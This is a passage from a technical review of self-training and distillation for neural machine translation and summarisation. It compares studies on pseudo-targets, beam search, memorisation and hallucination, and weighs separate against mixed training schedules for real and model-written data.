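| 100,000 training inputs | Model's own | 16.0 | +0.4 |
| 100,000 new inputs | Model's own | 16.6 | +1.0 |
| 3.8 million new inputs | Model's own | 19.3 | +3.7 |
| 100,000 training inputs | Human | 11.3 | −4.3 |

With the same number of sentences, new inputs gave a gain of 1.0 point and old ones 0.4. Most of the full gain came from having 38 times as many new sentences. He et al. explain that old inputs did poorly because smoothing can cover only a limited area, as 100,000 training sentences let the model become consistent only around those sentences.

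In the last row, noise and human targets combined badly. The researchers argue that a model's own translation is simpler and easier to fit, while a human translation of a damaged sentence is too hard to learn from so little data and gives fine-tuning a poor starting point. Model-written targets were better than human ones for this first stage, even though the model that wrote them was trained on the same human targets.

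Old inputs have a second disadvantage, which also arises in a different form in summarisation. Ravaut, Joty and Chen (2022), in *Towards Summary Candidates Fusion*, built a model that reads a document together with 15 candidate summaries and writes a better one. To train it, they needed candidates for documents that already had human summaries. Their summariser had trained on those documents, so they expected it to summarise them better than unseen ones. A fusion model trained on these candidates would have learned to correct better summaries than it would receive for unseen documents.

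They solved this by splitting the training set:

1. Divide the training documents into two halves, A and B.
2. Train one summariser on A and another on B.
3. Use the first to summarise the documents in B and the second to summarise those in A.
4. Train the fusion model on all the resulting candidates.

Every candidate now comes from a model that was not trained on the document's human summary. After training, the fusion model receives candidates from a summariser trained on the whole set. This requires training two additional models, each on only half the data.

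The same problem arises when a translation model translates its own training sentences, because some of its outputs are copies of the human targets. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often this happens in large models trained on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs. Across five translation directions, the models reproduced an average of 18.4% of the human targets word for word. Some of these were probably short sentences with one obvious translation, but any exact copy adds nothing to what the real data already provides for self-training. A developer who judges pseudo-targets by their quality on training inputs will also overestimate their quality on new inputs.

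The split-half procedure would remove this bias from self-training on old inputs. It would not cover a wider range of sentences, and if real data is scarce, a model trained on half of it may produce much worse targets. The comparison by He and colleagues doesn't separate the two disadvantages, so it can't show how much of the missing gain the procedure might recover.

### Learning to imitate beam search

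Beam search contributed less of the gain than dropout did, and Kim and Rush's distillation experiments suggest how it contributed. They compared greedy decoding with beam search before and after training on beam outputs, and their English–German results include a model trained on its own outputs.

| Model and training targets | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam of five | Average probability of the greedy output |
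|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, human targets | 17.7 | 19.5 | 1.3% |
| Student, human targets | 14.7 | 17.6 | 0.9% |
| Student, teacher's beam outputs | 18.9 | 19.0 | 16.9% |
| Teacher, fine-tuned on selected outputs from its own beam | 19.6 | 19.8 | 8.2% |

A student trained on human text gained 2.9 points from using beam search instead of greedy decoding. After training on the teacher's beam outputs, it gained only 0.1, because it had learned to produce such outputs without searching. Its greedy output now scored higher than the teacher's greedy output. This change came from a sharper output distribution. As the last column shows, the student gave its greedy output almost 19 times as much probability as before.

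Sharpening made the student a worse model of human translation. Its perplexity on human-written test translations rose from 8.2 to 22.7, which means the typical probability it gave to each token fell from about 12% to 4%. BLEU still improved because it scores only the one translation that the model outputs. A developer who needs varied translations, or who uses the model's probabilities to compare candidates, might therefore be worse off despite the higher BLEU score.

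The last row of the table shows the teacher fine-tuned on its own outputs. Kim and Rush ran beam search with a width of 35 over about half the training set, kept the candidate for each sentence with the highest BLEU against the human translation, and fine-tuned the teacher on these candidates with a low learning rate. Greedy decoding improved by 1.9 BLEU points and beam search by only 0.3. On Thai–English, the gains were 1.3 and 0.3. Greedy decoding with the fine-tuned model matched beam search with the original, so the main benefit was less computation during decoding, even though human translations were used to choose the targets.

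This fits the finding by He and colleagues that beam outputs were only slightly better than samples as training targets. It can't explain their main result, because they used beam search for every test and still saw gains of two to four points in one round.

### Memorisation and hallucination

BLEU scores reveal little about rare but severe failures, such as a translation unrelated to its source. Dankers and Raunak studied whether a student inherits such failures from its teacher. For each translation direction, they trained three models: a large teacher on human targets, a smaller student on the teacher's greedy translations of the same inputs, and a baseline of the student's size on the human targets. The student's average scores fell between those of the teacher and the baseline. From English to German, for example, BLEU was 33.1 for the teacher, 32.5 for the student and 30.2 for the baseline.

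The researchers then looked for three faults:

- In extractive memorisation, the model writes the complete training target even though it has seen at most 75% of the source. Given a Polish phrase that means only "the representation of Trinidad and Tobago", a student wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team".
- In an oscillatory hallucination, the model gets stuck and repeats the same two words at least ten times.
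- In a detached or "natural" hallucination, the model gives the same translation for at least five different sources.

Compared with the baseline, students had on average 57% more extractive memorisation, 31% more oscillatory hallucinations and about 14% more detached ones. The increase in oscillatory hallucinations varied widely, and Polish–English showed none. All these faults are rare. For English–German, oscillatory hallucinations rose from 14 to 21 per 100,000 translations, and the number of memorised examples rose from about 12,000 to 22,000 in a set of 48 million.

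The increase in memorisation is odd because the students were trained on human targets only where the teacher had reproduced them exactly, which was 18.4% of the time, while the baseline was trained on all of them. Students also memorised translations that the teacher had produced. For example, one source sentence ended with the name of a website, which the teacher correctly kept in its translation. After training on that translation, the student produced the name even when given only the beginning of the sentence, though the teacher did not.

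In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) showed that particular patterns of noise in the training data can produce both detached and oscillatory hallucinations. They also described how back-translation and distillation amplify the problem. Keeping human text on the target side, as back-translation does, therefore doesn't protect a model completely.

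However, students also avoided some of their teachers' errors. Dankers and Raunak sorted the training examples by an automatic quality estimate that needs no reference translation. On the worst examples, many of which probably paired a sentence with the wrong translation, the students' translations scored higher than those of both the teachers and the baselines. The teachers had reproduced few of these bad targets, so the students trained on cleaner data. The students also copied their teachers less on these examples than on others. Training on the teachers' outputs therefore passed on the faults the teachers had learned but not the noise they had failed to learn.

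The teacher's decoding method also affected the student's faults. When the teacher used a wider beam instead of greedy decoding, the student's rate of oscillatory hallucinations fell below the baseline's. Detached hallucinations decreased only slightly and were still much more common than in the baseline, and memorisation fell less consistently. Translation quality dropped a little for English–German and hardly changed for French–German. Dankers and Raunak therefore advise against greedy decoding for distillation.

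Briefly fine-tuning the teacher before it generated the student's targets worked better. The fine-tuning ran for 200 steps on 500,000 training examples that the teacher translated confidently and almost exactly as the human had. This cut the student's oscillatory hallucinations by 59% and its extractive memorisation by 24% on average, with almost no change in BLEU, though the effect on memorisation varied widely between languages. Fine-tuning on random examples did not reduce the hallucinations.

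### How far the evidence from distillation carries over

The 57% and 31% increases compare a student with a baseline model of the same size. For self-training, the closest way to check whether a model becomes worse than it was before is to compare the student with its teacher. The student had less extractive memorisation than the teacher. From English to German, the rate fell from 0.88% to 0.63% of exactly reproduced targets. The student produced more oscillatory hallucinations than the teacher in all five directions, but so did the baseline, which was never trained on model-written targets, so some of the increase must come from the smaller network.

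In an additional English–German experiment, Dankers and Raunak trained a student as wide as a standard large Transformer, which made it close to the teacher in size. This student translated better than its teacher and memorised less, but it hallucinated more. This is probably the best available hint of what one round of self-training on old inputs does to these faults, although it rests on one language pair. The student also started from new parameters and was not fine-tuned on human text afterwards. Such fine-tuning might have removed some of the faults.

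Gains in average quality carry over less well to self-training, because the small student had a stronger teacher. Errors spread the same way with or without a stronger teacher, because a model of any size can learn a wrong phrase from its targets.

### Translation with large language models

More recent work starts from language models trained on enormous amounts of text, which can translate to some extent without any translation training. Self-training these models has had results ranging from large gains to complete failure.

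In *CycleDistill*, Halder, Jayakumar and Dabre (2025) had models translate 20,000 sentences from an Indian language into English, fine-tuned them on the results, and repeated this for three rounds. They measured quality with chrF, which works like BLEU but counts matching runs of characters and combines precision with recall. Nearly all the gain came in the first round, when Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized model from Google, improved from 41 to 61 on Bengali, from 48 to 64 on Hindi and from 40 to 60 on Malayalam.

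These gains are too large to attribute to new knowledge of the languages. Adding four example translations to the prompt cut the original model's Malayalam score from 40 to 15, which suggests its output depended heavily on the form of the prompt. Fine-tuning may have taught it to respond with a plain translation every time, which a model can learn from its own better outputs.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was less stable. Its Malayalam score rose from 23 to 43 in the first round and 46 in the second, then fell to 18 in the third. The models could barely translate Manipuri, and self-training brought no real improvement in any round.

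Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, applied the same recipe to a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model translated 40,000 sentences per direction by sampling at a low temperature, then trained for three rounds on its own translations and no human ones. In Swahili and Odia, a language of eastern India, it ended up worse than before on every valid measure. After training to translate into Odia, 99% of its outputs contained no Odia script, and most were in English. Some repeated the source sentence.

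They also ran back-translation with the same model and the same sentences, again without human translations. The only essential difference was that the model had written the source side of each pair instead of the target side.

| Scores for Odia (chrF++, a variant of chrF) | Into Odia | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.2 | 17.8 |
| Self-training | 0.5 | 14.2 |
| Back-translation | 19.4 | 27.1 |

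Back-translation without any human-translated pairs still gave poor translations, but it improved the model because every target was real text in the right language. Self-training reinforced an existing error, so a model that sometimes answered in English learned to do so almost always.

The neural metric XCOMET-XXL, which doesn't check the language of a translation, did not detect the collapse. It scored the useless outputs between 30 and 42, compared with about 20 for the original model. Without the character-based metric, these scores would have made the failed run look like a success. Bathla and colleagues discarded them as invalid.

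Bathla and colleagues conclude that Odia failed because the model was too weak, but the English–Nepali model of He and colleagues was also very weak and improved. The Nepali model had trained on 560,000 real pairs, which at least taught it to write in Nepali, and it returned to those pairs after each round of pseudo-training. It also used beam search, stronger dropout and input noise. The Odia model had none of these corrections, so the results can't show how much its weakness alone contributed.

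Starting with a stronger model does not guarantee a gain either. *MBR and QE Finetuning* (2023) reports that fine-tuning translation models on their beam-search outputs lowered quality, while fine-tuning on candidates chosen by a better criterion than probability raised it in both language pairs tested. The models could apparently already produce better training examples than their most probable translations.

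Combining several models can also produce better targets. In *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026) trained up to ten models on the same language pair without human translations, each with a different third language to learn as well. The models then translated jointly, averaging their next-token scores at each step, and all of them trained on the result. Joint translation gave an average advantage of 1.7 chrF points out of English and 0.67 into English over the best single model, which had received the same amount of further training on its own translations.

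The advantage is modest, but the comparison holds the amount of training constant and changes only where the translations come from. Averaging can cancel a mistake that one model makes and the others don't, but models built from the same pretrained network are likely to share many mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

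## Separate or mixed training: direct comparisons

Access to human translations may partly explain why the English–Nepali model improved through self-training while the Odia model collapsed. Developers who have such data can mix them with the pseudo-targets or save them for a final training stage. Saving them usually works better in direct comparisons, by anywhere from almost nothing to three BLEU points. In most of these comparisons, a model other than the one being trained generated the pseudo-targets.

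### The two schedules as losses

Let L_real be the average cross-entropy over N real pairs, and L_pseudo the average over M inputs with pseudo-targets. A separate schedule minimises these one after the other:

Stage 1: minimise L_pseudo(θ), starting from the initial parameters

Stage 2: minimise L_real(θ), starting from the parameters that stage 1 produced

A mixed schedule minimises a weighted sum in a single run:

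L_mixed(θ) = w × L_real(θ) + (1 − w) × L_pseudo(θ)

If the developer concatenates the two sets, the weight on real data is w = N/(N + M). With the 100,000 real pairs and 3.8 million pseudo-pairs of the English–German experiment, w is 2.6%, so a batch of 1,000 pairs contains about 26 human translations. Developers can raise w by upsampling, which means showing each real pair u times as often. The weight is then uN/(uN + M). Equal weight requires u = 38, so the model sees each human translation 38 times for each pass through the pseudo-pairs.

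Upsampling real data helps more with some decoding methods than with others. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) reports experiments with 5 million real and 24 million back-translated pairs. Beam and greedy outputs worked much better when the real pairs were upsampled, while sampled outputs and beam outputs with added noise needed no upsampling. The paper attributes this to beam and greedy text being less varied and easier to fit, which makes it a weaker training signal. Back-translation uses the generated text as input, and the effect may differ when that text is the target.

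### What a final stage on real data can correct

If both sets cover the same kinds of input and the model is flexible enough, a mixed loss is lowest when the model's distribution is the weighted average of the human and pseudo-target distributions. Suppose the pseudo-targets mistranslate a certain word 80% of the time, the human translations never do, and nothing in the inputs distinguishes the bad cases. With a weight w of 2.6% on the human targets, the best fit gives the wrong translation a probability of 0.974 × 80% = 78%. With equal weights this falls to 40%, so greedy decoding picks the correct word. The switch occurs at w = 37.5%, where (1 − w) × 80% is one half. In the last stage of a separate schedule, the loss contains only human targets, so the best fit doesn't make this mistake.

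However, training may stop well short of the best fit. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) shows how close it gets for a linear model that sees each example once, when human and model-written labels follow different coefficients. In one dimension, suppose the human slope is 1 and the model-written slope is 1.5. If 90% of the data are model-written, training converges to a slope of 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, and adding more data in the same proportions doesn't help. In general, the remaining error is proportional to the square of the model-written share.

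If stage 1 of a separate schedule converges, stage 2 starts at a slope of 1.5. Each step on real data multiplies the average distance from the correct slope by 1 − γλ, where γ is the step size and λ is larger for patterns that are more prominent in the inputs. Fifty steps leave 0.5% of the distance if γλ is 0.1, but 95% if it is 0.001. Li and Zou prove that the error goes to zero with unlimited real data. When real data are limited, the final stage mainly corrects errors in common patterns, and mistakes in rare constructions can remain.

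A final stage also has risks. The model can forget useful things it learned from pseudo-targets if the real set covers a narrower range of text, and it can memorise the real set if that set is small. He et al. fine-tuned for 100,000 updates of about 33,000 tokens each. At roughly 30 tokens per sentence, that is more than a thousand passes over their 100,000 real pairs. Their baseline began to overfit, so they kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on held-out data.

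Training on real data can't always make up for a bad first stage on model-written text. Li and Zou show that, in their linear setting, the first stage helps only if the parameters it produces leave less error after the real-data updates than the original parameters would. They also trained small language models on Wikipedia text and on samples from DistilGPT-2, another small model. When model-written text replaced part of the real text, mixing the two gave worse results than training on real text alone, especially when 90% of the text was model-written. Training on them separately reduced the damage. When model-written text was added to a fixed amount of real text, a first stage on good samples improved the model, but one on very erratic samples, drawn at a temperature of 4, made it worse even after the final stage on real text.

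### The comparison by He and colleagues

The most direct evidence on self-made data comes from an appendix in which He and colleagues report three rounds of noisy self-training under both separate and mixed schedules, using the data from their main English–German experiment. For the mixed runs, they tuned the upsampling rate. They also tried a filter that kept the 2.5 million highest-confidence translations in the first round, 3 million in the second and all 3.8 million in the third.

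| Training | BLEU, all pseudo-targets | BLEU, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 21.8 | 21.6 |
| Mixed | 18.8 | 20.0 |
| Baseline, real data only | 15.6 | – |

The noise in these runs came from paraphrases, which probably explains the small difference from the 21.4 that the researchers obtained with random damage.

Both schedules improved on the baseline, but the separate schedule beat the mixed one by 3.0 points without the filter and 1.6 with it. He and colleagues tuned the weight on real data, so its low share of 2.6% can't be the whole reason for the gap. The filter helped only the mixed schedule. A plausible explanation is that bad pseudo-targets influence a mixed run until the end, while the final stage of a separate schedule corrects many of the errors the filter would have prevented.

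The two schedules may not have had equal amounts of training. In each round, the separate schedule had 300,000 updates on pseudo-targets and 100,000 on real pairs. The paper states no budget for the mixed runs and doesn't report the upsampling rate that worked best. Some of the gap could therefore come from longer training or from restarting the learning rate in the second stage. The comparison also covers only one language pair and one size of real dataset. He et al. describe separate training as "better or equal" in their preliminary experiments, so the two schedules may sometimes have tied. They also preferred separate training because it avoids tuning a weight.

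The amount of pseudo-data probably matters too. Kiyono, Suzuki and colleagues varied it while training models to correct grammar in *An Empirical Study of Incorporating Pseudo Data into Grammatical Error Correction* (2019). They had 561,000 real pairs and created pseudo-data by using a reverse model to put errors into correct sentences. The scores below are F0.5, which combines precision and recall, giving precision more weight. The baseline scored 38.8.

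| Pseudo-pairs | Share of real pairs if mixed | Mixed | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million | 29% | 40.4 | 41.1 |
| 14 million | 4% | 40.3 | 44.5 |

Using ten times more pseudo-data raised the score by 3.4 points under the separate schedule but did not raise it under the mixed one. Kiyono and colleagues suggest that the pseudo-data dominated the training signal in the larger mixed run, which simply concatenated the two sets. The targets were human sentences, as in back-translation, so artificial inputs can apparently outweigh real ones even when every target is correct.

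Mixed training did better in one test, which used 1.4 million pairs made by damaging sentences at random instead of using a reverse model. It scored 41.0, while separate training scored 38.5, slightly below the baseline. The random errors may have been too unlike real ones to give the final stage a good starting point, though the pairs were still useful alongside real data.

### Comparisons with text from another model

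Three studies from 2024 compared separate and mixed training for language models and summarisers, but none trained a model on its own outputs. *Real-time Speech Summarization for Medical Conversations* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) combined GPT-3.5 Turbo summaries of 18,981 Vietnamese medical texts with about 1,800 summaries edited by people. *AugSumm* (Jung, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to summarise instructional videos from their sound, using human summaries and GPT-3.5 paraphrases of those summaries.

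Sultan, Ganhotra and Fernandez Astudillo (2024), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Few-Shot Generation of Content-Grounded QA Conversations*, trained Falcon-7B to answer questions from a document, or to say that the document doesn't contain the answer. The larger Falcon-40B generated 10,000 training conversations, half of them with help from a third model, Flan-UL2-20B. The real dataset had 1,037 conversations.

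| Study and measure | Real only | Model-written only | Mixed | Model-written, then real | Real, then model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le-Duc and colleagues, ROUGE-L, average of five models | 49.1 | 48.9 | 50.6 | 50.7 | – |
| Jung and colleagues, ROUGE-L | 57.5 | 35.7 | 47.3 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| Sultan and colleagues, F1 | 35.7 | 34.2 | 46.1 | 48.1 | 27.5 |

For medical summaries of whole conversations, the two schedules had almost the same average scores. The separate schedule was better for three of the five models, tied for one and worse for one, but on ROUGE-2, mixing was better for three. One reason may be that the real summaries began as GPT-3.5 drafts, which people then edited. The real and generated summaries were therefore more alike than human and machine text usually are, so a final stage had less to correct.

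The model that did worse, ViPubmedT5, scored 48.80 after the separate schedule and 48.81 after training on the real summaries alone, and its other scores were almost as close. The first stage, which used 18,981 model-written summaries, seems to have had no lasting effect. The final stage may have erased what the model learned from them. If so, mixed training, which scored 50.45, preserved something that the separate schedule lost.

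Le-Duc and colleagues also tested whether a second stage of training helps regardless of the data used. They trained a summariser on 6,000 GPT-written summaries of medical questions, and it scored 50.6 on ROUGE-L. A second stage on 250 human summaries raised the score to 57.7, while one on 250 more GPT summaries gave 50.1. Training on the 250 human summaries alone gave 55.7. The second-stage improvement therefore came from the human summaries, and training on GPT summaries first added about two points over using human summaries alone.

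The results for video summaries are harder to interpret. Mixing lowered ROUGE-L by about ten points compared with training on human summaries alone, while the separate schedule raised it by 1.5. But the human summaries were YouTube users' descriptions inserted into predefined sentence patterns, and a model that also learns from paraphrases will probably reproduce those patterns less often. The mixed model scored higher than the baseline on UniEval, a neural metric, for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The drop in ROUGE-L may therefore reflect a change of style more than worse summaries. If users want the exact style of the human summaries, ending training on human text is clearly better.

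Training on human summaries first and paraphrases second scored 58.8, which is also strange because training on paraphrases alone scored 35.7. If the second stage had taken full effect, it should have moved the model towards the style of the paraphrases. But on a test set with paraphrases as references, the model scored 36.79, barely above the baseline's 36.77. The second stage probably changed the model very little, and some of the gain from two stages may come from additional training. Jung and colleagues didn't test a second stage on the same human summaries, which would have measured this effect.

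For Falcon-7B, by contrast, the order made a large difference. Training on real conversations last gave an F1 score of 48.1, two points more than mixing, while training on them first gave 27.5, less than using either dataset alone. This F1 score is the harmonic mean of the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. The model that finished on machine-written conversations scored 89.6 on unanswerable questions and 16.2 on answerable ones, so it said far too often that the document had no answer. Sultan and colleagues expected a drop because the machine-written conversations came from Wikipedia passages unrelated to the test questions.

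The small advantage of separate training over mixing is less certain. The researchers used the same development set to choose the best version of each model and to produce these scores. For separate training, they made 15 passes over the model-written data and then 5 over the real data, but they reported no separate number of passes for the mixed runs.

The result is similar but weaker for document classification. Wang and Yoshinaga (2023), in *Summarization-based Data Augmentation for Document Classification*, shortened film reviews with a summariser and trained a classifier to predict their ratings on a ten-point scale. Accuracy was 56.6% without the summaries, 55.8% when they were mixed with the full reviews, and 57.6% when the classifier trained on the summaries first and the full reviews last. That separate schedule began with only two labels, positive and negative. When it used the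 original ten labels from the start, accuracy was 57.2%. Because the classifier produces a label and the labels came from people, this experiment provides little evidence about copying errors in generated text.

### How much model-written text to mix in

A developer who mixes the data has to set w, and the best value varies widely between studies. For Falcon-7B, w hardly mattered. Sultan and colleagues raised the number of machine-written conversations added to the 1,037 real ones from 2,000 to 10,000. This lowered the real share from 34% to 9%, but the score stayed between 45.3 and 46.2.

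Recent work on large language models has mostly measured mixing ratios during pretraining, when the model learns to continue ordinary text. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), which covers models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, performance stayed within 3% of the baseline when up to 20% of the data were synthetic, but was 8–15% worse beyond 30%. Larger models tolerated about twice the share of synthetic data that smaller ones did. Li and Zou found the opposite in their small language models, where the larger ones lost more from mixing at small and medium training budgets. They attribute this to higher-capacity models fitting the errors in the model-written data more closely.

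*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) reports that training on a mixture of real and synthesised documents produced the best models. In the same kind of test in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best share of synthetic text was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion. Real text was of higher quality, but repeating it brought diminishing returns, so synthetic documents became useful once the model had seen the real ones often enough. These percentages are rough because the researchers compared only three amounts of synthetic text for the smaller model.

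Sometimes the ratio of real to synthetic text makes no measurable difference. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes three runs that each trained the same partly trained model on 10 billion more tokens. One used real web text, one used questions and answers rewritten from the same documents, and one mixed the two. Their average benchmark scores were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), however, found that adding original web text to synthetic text improved the results for every rewriting prompt tested. The improvement came mainly from tests of everyday language understanding.

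These five papers varied the amount of synthetic text, not the order of the data. Two of them also used rewritten human documents, which are probably easier to produce accurately than translations. Their percentages therefore can't be used as safe limits for beam-search targets. In the English–German experiment, pseudo-targets outnumbered real ones by 38 to 1, and the model still improved under both schedules.

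The origin of the text can matter more than the mixing ratio. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) includes six pilot comparisons of ways to train a model to reason more briefly. Training on the model's own correct outputs left accuracy unchanged at 49%, while four recipes with data written by others lowered it by 5 to 14 points, regardless of content quality. Even the model's outputs from one training stage earlier no longer counted as its own. Results with GPT-3.5 summaries or Falcon-40B conversations may therefore overstate the harm of mixing when a model writes its own targets. However, this experiment kept only correct outputs, which removes the errors that make self-training risky.

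### Which schedule suits which conditions

A separate schedule is the better default when pseudo-targets greatly outnumber real ones, when they contain consistent errors or a different style, and when the goal is to write like the human targets. It also requires enough real data to correct those errors without overfitting. One compromise is to train on mixed data first and finish on real data alone. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, this scored 59.4, slightly more than the 59.0 from starting with model-written summaries only.

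Mixing makes more sense when the two sets are similar in size and style, or when the pseudo-targets cover topics missing from the real data that the model might forget in a final stage. It is also worth trying when the pseudo-data would give a poor starting point but still add variety, as the randomly damaged sentences did in grammar correction. Little evidence supports finishing training on model-written text, which did serious damage in one experiment and seems to have changed almost nothing in another.

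Nearly all of this evidence for models trained purely on their own unselected outputs comes from one table by He and colleagues. A stronger test would use the same self-generated targets and the same total number of updates for separate and mixed training, tune the mixing weight, repeat each run several times, and give the baseline a second stage on real data. It should also count specific errors, such as dropped negations, because the linear theory suggests that rare mistakes are most likely to survive a short final stage.

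## Summarisation: benchmark results and inherited habits

Self-training helps summarisers under much the same conditions as it helps translation models, when real data is scarce, new inputs are plentiful and training ends with a stage on human-written text. When training used neither new inputs nor human summaries, beam-search targets made a strong summariser slightly worse. Models also inherit habits from their pseudo-targets. Summarisers copy far more of an article than people do, and models trained on their summaries copy even more.

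### Why summaries are hard to learn from

Unlike a translation, a summary leaves out most of its source, and people disagree about what to keep. In *Noisy Self-Knowledge Distillation for Text Summarization*, Liu, Shen and Lapata (2020) cite studies in which people picked different sentences to summarise the same text, or wrote summaries that differed in both style and content. Yet most training sets contain only one human summary per article, so training with cross-entropy penalises equally good alternatives.

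In one example, the human summary of a report on Welsh school exams says that more than half of pupils passed for the third year running. A model wrote that two thirds of pupils got grades from A* to C. Both could be good summaries, but they have few words in common, so the model's would get a low ROUGE score.

The human summaries are also noisy. Paying people to write hundreds of thousands of summaries is unrealistic, so researchers usually reuse text that already accompanies an article. XSum, a standard dataset, takes the first sentence of a BBC article as the summary and the rest as the input. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet-point highlights that journalists wrote for their stories. An opening sentence may contain a name or a number that appears nowhere else in the article. A model trained on many such pairs learns to invent details that aren't in its input. Liu and colleagues name this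 noise as one reason summarisers hallucinate.

Copying is the opposite fault, and on some datasets it scores well on ROUGE. A program that returns the first three sentences of each CNN/DailyMail article gets a ROUGE-1 score of 40.4, slightly more than the 40.2 of a Transformer trained from scratch on 287,000 articles. On XSum, returning the first sentence of the input scores only 16.3, while the Transformer scores 31.0.

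### New inputs with few human summaries

He et al. tested noisy self-training on Gigaword, a dataset made up mostly of short news sentences paired with condensed versions. They kept 100,000 or 640,000 of its 3.8 million pairs as real data and used the remaining sentences without their summaries. In a third experiment, they used all 3.8 million pairs and added about 4 million texts that the dataset's creators had left out because their summaries were poor.

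| Real pairs | Texts without summaries | ROUGE-1, real data only | Noisy self-training | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.7 million | 30.4 | 34.1 | 32.2 |
| 640,000 | 3.2 million | 35.8 | 36.6 | 37.3 |
| 3.8 million | 4 million | 37.9 | 38.6 | – |

The gain was 3.7 points with the smallest real dataset and less than one point with the larger ones. ROUGE-2 followed the same pattern, rising by 3.2, 1.2 and 0.5 points.

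In the first two experiments, the extra texts came from the same dataset as the real pairs, so the score of 37.9 for training on all the human summaries is what the model would have reached with human summaries of those texts. With 100,000 real pairs, human summaries would have raised the score by 7.5 points, and the model's own summaries raised it by about half that. With 640,000 real pairs, the model's summaries raised it by 0.8 points, compared with 2.1 for human summaries.

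In back-translation for summarisation, a reverse model writes a longer text for each human summary. In these experiments, back-translation had access to millions of human summaries that self-training never used, yet it did worse than self-training with 100,000 real pairs. The reverse model has to invent the details that a summary omits, which is probably difficult after so little training. He and colleagues suggest that back-translation remained effective with 640,000 pairs because short sentences and their summaries are similar enough for the task to work in both directions.

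The two methods also used different schedules, as self-training finished on real data alone while back-translation mixed real and generated pairs. In translation, training on the two kinds of data separately had beaten mixing them by up to three BLEU points, so the schedule may explain some of the 1.9-point advantage at 100,000 pairs.

New articles also help when a larger model writes the summaries. In *A Systematic Study of Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Generation* (2023), a small summariser was already trained on a larger model's summaries of its training articles. Adding the larger model's summaries of new articles raised most of the small model's scores by half a point to one point.

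### Whose summaries the model learns from

Palen-Michel and Lignos (2025), in *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, worked with much less data, with fewer than 1,000 human summaries for many of their languages. They fine-tuned mT5, a pretrained multilingual model, on news summaries, producing one model for each language and one for all languages. They then used the all-language model to summarise Wikipedia articles and mixed these pseudo-summaries with the human ones to train new models of both kinds.

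They compared this with two other ways of making training data. In the extractive method, the LexRank algorithm picked two central sentences from each Wikipedia article as its summary. In back-summarisation, a reverse model wrote an artificial article from those two sentences. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for the seven languages with the least data in one of the two datasets.

| Language | One language, human only | With pseudo-summaries | With back-summarisation | Multilingual, human only | With pseudo-summaries |
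|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorani Kurdish | 40.3 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
| Haitian Creole | 24.8 | 28.0 | 28.2 | 30.5 | 27.3 |
| Armenian | 28.0 | 33.1 | 20.2 | 35.8 | 30.0 |
| Georgian | 22.7 | 27.3 | 28.1 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Khmer | 34.2 | 35.0 | 34.8 | 41.3 | 37.8 |
| Kurmanji Kurdish | 25.6 | 30.4 | 29.1 | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| Macedonian | 26.0 | 26.1 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 26.0 |

Palen-Michel and Lignos call the method self-training in both cases, but for the single-language models it was distillation. Those models trained on pseudo-summaries from a multilingual model that was better in each of these languages, and they gained 3.5 points on average. The multilingual model trained on summaries from the same kind of model and lost 4.4 points on average. Across all 22 test sets in the multilingual experiment, its score fell on 21 and stayed the same on one.

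Errors in the pseudo-summaries can't be the only reason for this loss, because the other two methods usually lowered the multilingual scores too. On Lao, the score fell from 44.1 to 29.9 with pseudo-summaries, 30.0 with LexRank's extracts and 31.3 with back-summarisation. All the added data came from Wikipedia, while the tests used news. Each language also appeared at a fixed rate in training, so every Wikipedia example replaced a human news summary, and there was no final training stage on human summaries. Under these conditions, even accurate pseudo-summaries might have lowered the score.

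The highest score for Sorani Kurdish, 51.8, came from a single-language model trained with LexRank's extracts. These consist entirely of copied sentences, so copying may work well on that test set. The results also come from single training runs, scored only by automatic metrics.

Sahu, Vechtomova and Laradji (2024), in *A Guide To Effectively Leveraging LLMs for Low-Resource Text Summarization*, also relied on a stronger model. They trained a small model to pick out the most important sentences in customer-service conversations, starting with only 50 labelled conversations. In each round, the small model labelled new conversations, and the researchers kept the 50 labels in which it was most confident. The much larger Llama-3-70B then replaced these with its own summaries and rated them, and the five best joined the training set. This method reached a ROUGE-1 score of 58.4, compared with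 49.0 for an earlier system that started with the same number of labelled conversations and added only its own labels. The small model scored 50.1 when trained on the labelled conversations alone, so plain self-training seems to have added nothing here, although the 49.0 and 50.1 come from different implementations.

### Choosing which articles to learn from

Feng and colleagues looked for a way to improve a summariser using its own output, without a final stage of training on human-written text. They used the English part of XL-Sum, whose training set has 307,000 BBC articles with professionally written summaries. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023, on about 38,000 of these pairs (12.5%), then used the fine-tuned model to summarise all 307,000 articles by greedy decoding. They trained new Llama-2 models only on these generated summaries, using 12.5%, 25% or 50%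 of them. They compared four ways of choosing the summaries and measured the results by ROUGE-1.

| Summaries chosen | Result compared with the generator |
|---|---|
| At random | Worse with 12.5%, nearly equal with more data |
| Those the generator rated most probable | Better |
| Those a fine-tuned Llama-3 rated most probable | About the same as random selection |
| Those with the highest ROUGE score against the human summary | Better at every size |

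Feng and colleagues call the first result model collapse, a term they use whenever a model trained on synthetic data performs worse than its generator. Here it refers to a modest drop in ROUGE after one round.

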